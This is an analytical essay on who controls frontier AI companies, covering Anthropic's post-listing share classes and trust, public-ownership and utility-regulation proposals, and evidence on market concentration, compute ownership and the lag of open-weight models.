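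According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own about 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would still keep control, because the Class F share holds 50.1% of the vote however many other shares they sell or donate. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders.

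The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, four were serving: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS. Fontaine helps choose Anthropic's board, which is a reason for some caution about CNAS's judgments on how AI companies behave.

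Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. But the shares carry no general vote, so the fund has no say over how Anthropic builds its models.

### Who could stop a costly delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn $2 billion a month in profit, and its safety staff want three more months of testing. The delay would cost $6 billion.

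If the managers agreed with the safety staff, investors could do very little. Delaware law puts the board, not the shareholders, in charge of the business, and Class A holders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. The large business partners have no general vote, though some have other rights under supply and financing contracts. A shareholder could sue, but would probably lose if the directors had looked at the evidence. Only a majority of the board could order an immediate release, and that majority would have to include at least one director elected by the trust.

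Suppose the managers want to release the model and the trust's four directors want to wait. All four would have to vote together, since the other three directors owe their seats to the founders. Together, they could order the delay and replace the chief executive if he refused. But the decision would first have to reach them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such choices to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

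A single vacancy could also deprive the trust of its majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) found that the chief executive broke tied votes under the charter that applied before the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. So from then until at least early October, if the trust's three remaining directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided. Fried and Reiter list Amodei's sister and co-founder, Daniela, among the trust's directors in April, but loops says ordinary shareholders chose her. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust's majority depended on a founder even when every seat was filled.

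If the managers and the whole board wanted to release a model, the trustees could still replace the four directors they elected. Nobody outside the company could use its public purpose to force a delay. Anthropic's leaders therefore have a good deal of freedom to be careful at their shareholders' expense. Only the trust can require them to be careful, and it can be overruled.

### How others can overrule the trust

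In 2023, lawyers who advised on the trust described a "failsafe" that would let a supermajority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter, who call the failsafe a "kill switch", note that Anthropic had not published the figure by May 2026. The pre-listing charter had no such clause, as loops found. It allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The power to override the trust must therefore have been in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published either.

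The listing seems to have given the founders a central role in the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, presumably including this one. Stokel-Walker adds that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

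Employees might be a check in such a vote, since many joined because of the mission, but most staff at an AI company also own shares in it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, about 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Anthropic's staff might act differently, but this precedent gives reason to doubt that employees would side with a board against a popular chief executive.

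### The share sale and three measures of profit

Anthropic's public offering initially raised $81 billion in November. The banks that managed it then took up their full option on extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Seven business partners bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion, of which the company expected to keep about $117 billion. About $12.5 billion of that replaced financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading.

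Accounts of whether this company makes money seem to contradict one another. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, describes it as unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Mowshowitz calls it profitable. Both can be right, because they are using different measures:

- **Operating result:** revenue minus the costs of running the business, including costs that involve no payment in cash, such as shares given to staff.
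- **Cash flow:** the money that comes in minus the money that goes out.
- **Net result:** the operating result plus everything else that accounting rules count, including changes in the value of some debts.

The last item matters because Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no money. A hypothetical company shows how far the measures can diverge over six months.

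| Event (billions of dollars) | Operating result | Cash flow | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay 10 for services they have used | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Customers pay 3 in advance for next year | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| The company pays 9 for wages, computing and other bills | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| It gives staff shares worth 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Its convertible notes rise in value by 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
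| **Total** | **−2** | **+4** | **−22** |

Companies also publish "adjusted" operating results, which usually leave out the shares given to staff. On that basis the invented company made a profit of $1 billion. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which is a profit of about $1.8 billion. This is compatible with the positive cash flow and the $80 billion accounting loss that it reported for the first half of the year. The accounting loss did not take money out of the business, but existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company once lenders convert their notes into shares.

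Past cash flow is a poor guide to the next few years. According to the final prospectus, Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to compute and infrastructure, more than the October estimates. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that observers expect the company to burn through billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market.

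Anthropic could easily afford the $6 billion delay once. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the sale. But that money and the sale's proceeds together cover less than 30% of its commitments, so it has to keep growing or raise more money. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but the price they will pay for its shares determines how cheaply Anthropic can raise the rest.

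### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The prospectus warns investors that the mission might cost them money. Its cover calls the structure "novel" and sets out the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Lichtenberg quotes its warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Mowshowitz titles one part of his commentary "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". The warnings in the prospectus probably make a costly safety decision easier to defend, because a shareholder who bought after reading them will struggle to argue that the company hid the possibility.

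They do not commit Anthropic to making such a decision. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's position is that it will not slow down alone. Its only exception is that it is willing to accept embedded evaluators, presumably outside testers who work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals. A long delay by Anthropic alone, as in the example, would go against what it told investors to expect.

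Investors were not put off, and weak voting rights are now fairly common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures suggest founder control need not hurt investors, but few of the founders had promised to put anything ahead of profit.

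### Fried's warning from Ben & Jerry's

Most critics of mission-minded directors expect them to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but they also worry about trustees who choose their own successors. These trustees answer to nobody, and a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity gives them no measure of success, so they might hurt both investors and their own cause.

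Fried and Reiter's main precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". The two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

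The dispute has continued under the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever spun off in 2025. The independent board alleges that its parent stopped it from supporting causes central to its mission. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation said in July 2026 that it would close by the end of the year after Magnum cut its funding, according to Fortune (2026). Magnum calls the foundation's account a mischaracterisation.

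The case shows that mission directors can do expensive damage, but it does not clearly show that they had too much power. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, which helped it get around the board. Someone could just as reasonably conclude that the directors needed more authority.

Fried and Reiter's other example, OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, is also open to dispute. They think safety concerns were at least part of the reason, but an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. They found only three companies that have ever combined outside investors with mission guardians of this kind. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

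Supporters of Anthropic's approach could point to more encouraging examples, such as the chocolate company Hershey, which is controlled by a trust, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which is controlled by a foundation. Fried and Reiter reply that these controlling bodies rarely have a reason to sacrifice the companies' profits because they need the money to pay for their own work. Anthropic's trust doesn't depend on the company's profits in this way, so it is freer to choose safety over profit, but a serious conflict with investors is also more likely.

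In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still rated Anthropic as much less exposed than OpenAI, mainly because investors could remove the guardians. They expected a stock-market listing to dilute the founders and so make the kill switch easier for other investors to use. The listing instead gave the founders most of the general vote. If Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, the protection Fried and Reiter valued now depends on the founders at least as much as on outside investors.

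### Mowshowitz's doubts about the founders and the trust

Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees' backgrounds support his view. They have experience in public health, central banking, national security and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. The original five included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. A trustee can choose good directors without being able to test a model. But if the managers said a model was safe and their own safety staff disagreed, the trustees, and probably most of the directors, would need expert help to judge who was right.

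Founder control is not obviously bad for safety, since these founders left OpenAI and built the structure themselves. But it means the public relies more on seven people than on a legal commitment. Frazier calls the trust "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, and founder control is likewise a gamble on the founders' character.

The founders' control depends on their Class F share, which lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date. After the lapse, Class A shareholders would choose three board members, and the trust would still choose four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. By then, the trustees choosing the majority of the board may be people the founders never met. At Ben & Jerry's, about twenty years passed before the successors of a quiet board began fighting the owner.

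## The case for public ownership or public control

Advocates of public ownership or control would object that voters did not choose the leaders of private AI companies and cannot remove them, however good a company's charter is. This is true of Anthropic's founders and trustees, even if they turn out to be careful people. Advocates also expect companies to neglect work that would help many people but earn little. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for publicly built AI, argues that regulation alone lets citizens restrain AI development but not direct it.

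Supporters disagree about what the public should control. Some want governments to own data centres and train their own models. Others would leave the companies private but regulate them like railways or electricity suppliers. A more ambitious plan would have the United States, its allies and the leading companies build frontier AI together. A bill before Congress since June 2026 would give the public half the shares in the largest AI companies.

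### What governments have built

Switzerland's Apertus is a good example of a publicly built model. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Most developers of open-weight models publish little beyond the parameters, but the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page also provides the training data, code and methods.

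Training took three months on more than 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs), according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*. The model learned from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in over 1,000 languages. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts training compute for the larger Apertus at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

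EPFL's *Apertus* page says the supercomputing centre devoted over 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and related research. A Swiss journalist quoted by SwissCommunity put the cost at ten million francs and called the result "a modern art performance". That would be about a franc per GPU hour, which is cheap by commercial standards, so the ten million francs may not include the full cost of the computer. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap with rival models, but it is still weak at some important tasks.

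American programmes rely more on private companies. The National AI Research Resource offers researchers computing power, data and models, but most of its pilot's resources are donated. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) lists Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors. Researchers who want to study the frontier companies may therefore depend on those companies' goodwill. New York's Empire AI is more independent, because the state pays for its computing centre in Buffalo and researchers at Empire AI's partner universities guide the technical decisions.

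The US Department of Energy planned a larger programme called FASST, which would use the department's supercomputers and data for science, security and AI safety. The president's budget for 2025 requested $455 million for it. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, which means the FASST request equalled about two days of Microsoft's planned spending.

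The European Union has larger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to build AI "gigafactories" with private partners. Each would be a data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund was only about a quarter of what Microsoft planned to spend in one year.

### Utility rules for private companies

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, want the US government to own data centres, train models and hire its own experts. They would combine this with three kinds of rules for private companies, all with precedents in American utility law:

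- Structural separation would stop a company that supplies essential infrastructure from also selling services that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railway could overcharge rival mines.
- Non-discrimination rules would make infrastructure companies serve all customers on equal terms.
- Ownership limits would restrict foreign control of companies that matter to national security.

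Strict separation would bar Google from designing chips, renting out computing power and training Gemini within one company. A non-discrimination rule would require Amazon to offer a start-up the same cloud terms it offers Anthropic, in which it has invested.

These rules deal with concentration much better than with commercial pressure, which might even grow if there were more independent laboratories.

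Glenn Lockwood, an engineer with experience of government supercomputing, criticised the Vanderbilt paper. He points out that AI companies, unlike electricity suppliers, don't have to stay near their customers and could build data centres in countries with lighter rules. He also doubts that owning several layers is always an advantage. Nvidia, which leaves manufacturing to others, overtook Intel, which both designs and manufactures chips.

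Sitaraman and Pascal respond to the worry that regulation would hurt innovation with the example of AT&T, the former American telephone monopoly. Regulators controlled its prices and services, yet its Bell Labs still produced major inventions, which shows that close regulation can coexist with good research. But AT&T funded that research with the profits of a protected monopoly, while the proposed rules are meant to make AI markets more competitive.

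### A public stake in the companies

Senator Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so everyone should share in the wealth it creates. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take half the shares of each AI company once its annual AI sales reached $200 million. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from the AI business, so that the public owned half of the AI business only.

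An independent seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). The fund would start at an estimated $7 trillion and pay every American a yearly dividend. Paying each person $1,000, the amount Alaska's oil fund paid its residents in 2025, would cost about $340 billion, nearly 5% of the fund. Companies that put most of their cash into data centres may have little left to pay shareholders, so the fund might have to sell shares to keep paying the dividend.

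Public shareholding could, in principle, make a race between companies safer. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test for another month, each gains by rushing. But a fund that owned half of both would earn the most if both waited. However, the fund would hold no shares in a Chinese competitor, and a commission strong enough to stop a race could also stop the companies from competing on price.

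Owning half of a company's shares might not give the public half the control. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares, for instance, would carry about a quarter of the general vote, which elects three of the company's seven directors. The law would have to override the company's charter to give the public more control.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It had no cosponsors in June, Fortune (2026) reported, although President Trump had also proposed government stakes in AI companies. His administration had not said how large the stakes would be or what it would do with them. They were still under discussion in November, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

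### A joint project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer model, because allies share the costs while the United States leads. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

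The partners would begin with a pilot. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model under strict security. If the pilot worked, they would build larger data centres and gradually bring the remaining private and national frontier projects into the partnership. Eventually, chipmakers might temporarily sell their best chips only to the partnership.

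Belfield ranks three ways of developing advanced AI, with 1 as the best:

| What the project should be | Private companies | One national government | US-led alliance with companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
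| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and they don't show how large the differences are. Although Belfield favours a public role, he thinks a national project would be easier to misuse than a private one, because it would concentrate power and a government could use it to undermine democracy. He also ranks the alliance last for feasibility.

The alliance's advantage depends on whether the allies could restrain the United States. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, consulting its partners but giving them no formal vote. Their real power would be the threat to withdraw, which would be serious coming from some of them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has most of the advanced chip factories. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on American military protection, so they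 might hesitate to leave.

Belfield describes a technical safeguard that would give each partner a veto over large training runs. Chips would start such a run only after every partner had approved it cryptographically. Engineers would first have to develop this feature and build it into future chips without making them much slower or less secure.

Part of his case has weakened since he wrote the paper. He suggested that frontier data centres might eventually cost more than companies could pay, making a state effort necessary, but private investors have so far been willing to fund far more than governments have. The remaining reasons for the project are security, legitimacy and the chance to slow a race.

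### Countries without a frontier company

Neither an American public laboratory nor an American shareholding would give most countries' citizens much of a say. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, reported in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that 100 companies, mainly American and Chinese, accounted for 40% of global corporate R&D spending, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were absent from major discussions on governing AI. The spending figure covers corporate R&D in general, so it does not measure concentration in frontier AI specifically.

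The same concern has come up at the AI summits. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a declaration calling for wider access to AI and for avoiding market concentration. The United States and Britain did not sign. Such a declaration cannot give a small country any influence over when a company in San Francisco releases a model.

In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan want "middle powers" (countries with some resources but no frontier laboratory) to pool their efforts. These countries could share models and pay for services that let anyone use the models. A nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, already offers standalone web access to Apertus and other open models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that such services matter because a published model is of little use to someone without the computers and engineers to run it.

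Some countries may prefer to buy "sovereign AI" packages, in which a foreign company supplies systems that the government can partly control. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, warns that these can shift a country's dependence elsewhere or deepen it. A ministry might keep its data in the country, for example, but still need the supplier for every new model. Public ownership does not end dependence either, since the Swiss supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips.

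A pooled model could serve languages and public services that large companies neglect. Belfield's proposed alliance would help the poorest countries less, because members gain influence by contributing money, chips, energy or skilled staff.

### Skill, speed and second-best models

Lockwood's strongest objection is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that a sense of mission will attract affordable experts, but he says affordable AI experts don't exist. If the government trained its own, private companies could hire them away. He also thinks that copying the leading companies' infrastructure would waste public money, because the energy department's supercomputing programmes already get good results by working with contractors.

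Supporters of public AI concede part of this. The "Airbus for AI" proposal from Public AI says national laboratories lack funding, competitive pay and scale, and argues for combining the laboratories for that reason. Harvard's Ash Center recommends recruiting technical staff into government, training civil servants and sharing expertise between agencies. Sitaraman and Pascal add that even a government that buys from companies needs its own experts to judge whether a contractor's product is good and its price fair. That answer is persuasive for buying AI but less so for building it, since judging a model takes far fewer people than training one.

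Apertus is some evidence that universities can recruit enough people to train a respectable model. The model lags, but whether that matters depends on its purpose. Allen (2025) reported in *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* that the Swiss team never claimed to compete with companies that have multi-billion-dollar budgets.

A weaker public model can still limit what private companies charge. Suppose a private model would be worth $100 million a year to a health ministry. A public model would be worth $70 million and cost $20 million to run, leaving a net benefit of $50 million. The ministry should refuse to pay more than $50 million for the private one. But if the public model were worth only $20 million, it would bring no net benefit, and the company could charge almost $100 million.

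A public model that lags behind the most capable systems does much less to address their dangers. Safety researchers can learn from it, but they cannot use it to find abilities that only stronger models have. A public laboratory that tried to catch up would need far more money and would become another competitor.

### Whether the state would hold too much power

Sitaraman and Pascal think that if an AI system developed dangerous new abilities, public employees should be the first to encounter it. They say these employees would be publicly accountable and could study the system in a classified facility, without commercial pressure to release it. The government also has long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

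Secrecy and accountability are hard to combine. Belfield notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its funding from the vice president, the cabinet and Congress. A similarly secret AI project might be safe from theft and commercial pressure, but voters who didn't know about it could hardly object to it.

Public projects do not necessarily replace corporate power. The AI Now Institute warns that the federal government and the largest AI companies are already making exclusive deals over land and contracts, which keep power among a few players. Sitaraman and Parek write that the Chinese state has considerable influence over many leading technology companies and supports them with money and favourable rules. They call this "state-corporate fusion" and count it as one kind of public AI.

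The fusion of government and corporate power is worrying because governments and companies normally restrain each other. A government that depends on a company's models may hesitate to punish it, and a company that depends on government contracts may hesitate to refuse an improper request. Some companies with government contracts also negotiate voluntary safety commitments with the president, such as the White House Accord of September 2026. Public shareholding could add a financial conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 1%, a public fund with $7 trillion invested in them would lose $70 billion.

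Opponents of government control think these dangers rule it out, as Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected citizens' data in bulk. They propose strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI, which would operate alongside private companies so the state would not have a monopoly. Belfield suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving Congress and the courts strong oversight powers. These protections seem more adequate for a public data centre or a model like Apertus than for a single project that absorbs every frontier laboratory,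 because nobody outside that project could build a comparable system to check its work.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military safeguards can support either side. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the United States should not outsource the foundations of its security, and lists government-led model development among the alternatives. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company with other customers. The head of a government laboratory who received the same request would have to comply, resign or risk dismissal.

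## Whether the market is concentrated and whether rivals can still enter

The five views differ on four questions: whether rivals can still enter, whether mission controls survive financial pressure, whether companies give up revenue for safety, and whom their proposed rules would serve. Entry comes first because much else depends on it. If a newcomer can still build a competitive model, customers and staff can move to a competitor when a company behaves badly, and the case for delaying regulation keeps its main support.

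### How economists measure concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the squares. For four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the firm with 40% of this market accounts for more than half of the total. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

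Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US competition agencies consider a market above 1,800 points highly concentrated, and they presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, their contribution to the index would rise from 500 points to 900 and the total would rise to 3,400, so the firms would have to rebut that presumption. But the guidelines apply only to mergers, and no American law forbids market concentration in itself.

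Applying the index to AI requires first deciding what to count. OpenAI looks larger by users than by revenue because most of its users pay nothing, while Anthropic looks larger by revenue because of its business customers. Market shares for AI models are hard to obtain, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Better figures exist for chips and computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI chips, and its *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises data on who makes them. These shares are enough to calculate a rough index at several points in the industry.

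| What is counted | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models, April 2026 | 47 developers, treated as equal | 213 |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | Google 25%, Meta 10%, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle 36% together | About 1,200 |
| Cloud computing, 2023 | Three largest providers 74% together | At least 1,825 |
| AI computing power by chip designer, January 2026 | Nvidia over 60% | At least 3,600 |
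| Graphics processors (GPUs), 2023 | Nvidia 90% | At least 8,100 |

So someone can call the AI industry wide open or nearly a monopoly and have a number to support it. The second row is perhaps the most surprising, because critics worry a great deal about who owns compute, yet ownership scores well below the threshold of 1,800. The index depends on market shares, not on how large the companies are, so a market split among five giant companies can still score low. The figure assumes that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have equal shares, but an uneven split would not push it over the threshold.

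The index also treats every firm as independent. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, which competes with each of them, so they may have less reason to undercut it than firms with no stake in it would. The index measures current concentration, whereas the OECD thinks it matters more whether a market is contestable, meaning that newcomers can enter and customers can switch easily.

### The growth in developers and the fall in prices

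The OECD's strongest evidence of an open market comes from its data on models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks, such as reasoning and coding, rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% over the same period.

The researchers took their data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records what they cost. They scored each model's quality with a weighted index of common benchmarks and measured the price per token that a developer would pay to use it through the cloud. Each month they identified the cheapest model at every level of quality. The OECD calls these models the AI Economic Frontier. In three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier grew from two to eight, including both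 specialist AI companies and technology giants. A model usually stays there for only a few months.

This is good evidence that customers have more choice than they used to. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because a mediocre model can be on the OECD's frontier if nothing better is as cheap. The eight developers on that frontier may therefore not all be able to build the most capable models. Counting developers also gives one with hardly any customers the same weight as OpenAI.

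A lower price per token also doesn't always make a finished job cheaper. The OECD acknowledges that AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% but an agent needs ten times as many tokens for a job, the job costs twice as much as before. Prices can also go back up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such rise for an open-weight model.

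Following the leaders can take much less computing power than leading, which probably explains much of why new rivals have been able to enter. In Epoch AI's database, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148 on Epoch's capabilities index, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many, though it labels that estimate speculative. But Switzerland's publicly built Apertus took roughly as much computing power to train as Kimi and did not come as close to the leading models, so a newcomer also needs skill and good data.

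### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

An open-weight model makes entry easier because any company can build a product on it without training its own model or asking a rival for access. How much this helps depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both lags grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published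 the weights in November.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, slightly more than its estimate from the previous October, which is reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An undated analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not.

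The danger from an irreversible release is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in this area. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag using a separate Epoch AI index.

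A lag of a few months leaves the leaders with limited power over prices for routine work. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the latest open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. They argue that DeepSeek's R1, which caused alarm in 2025 but did little paid work, could not.

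Usage figures seem to confirm this. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. But OpenRouter passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, so it attracts people who like to switch. Its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly and every business that buys straight from Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also campaigns for open AI, but its own survey found that developers got products built on open models into regular use 12 percentage points less often than products built on closed ones. Mozilla attributes this to the difficulty of running open models rather than their quality.

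The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the leaders used their own models to speed up research and the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean closed models could handle tasks 4.6 times as long.

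Companies can also stop releasing open weights. Meta gave away its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's own service. Mozilla says that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Much of the current competition depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish models that are expensive to train.

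### Who owns the computing power

The evidence for concentration is strongest further down the supply chain, in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

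These are Epoch's estimates of who owns the chips, based on company accounts, chip sales and analysts' reports, so a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) looks at who uses the chips and finds that use is less concentrated than ownership. OpenAI, the largest user whose figures are reasonably clear, was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and to other kinds of AI.

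That spare capacity helps newcomers, but it may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In Epoch's illustration, if they started with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Epoch presents this as a naive projection, and chipmakers would soon be unable to supply growth that fast.

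The largest data centres already serve the leading AI companies. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with computers that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain, though their scale is clear.

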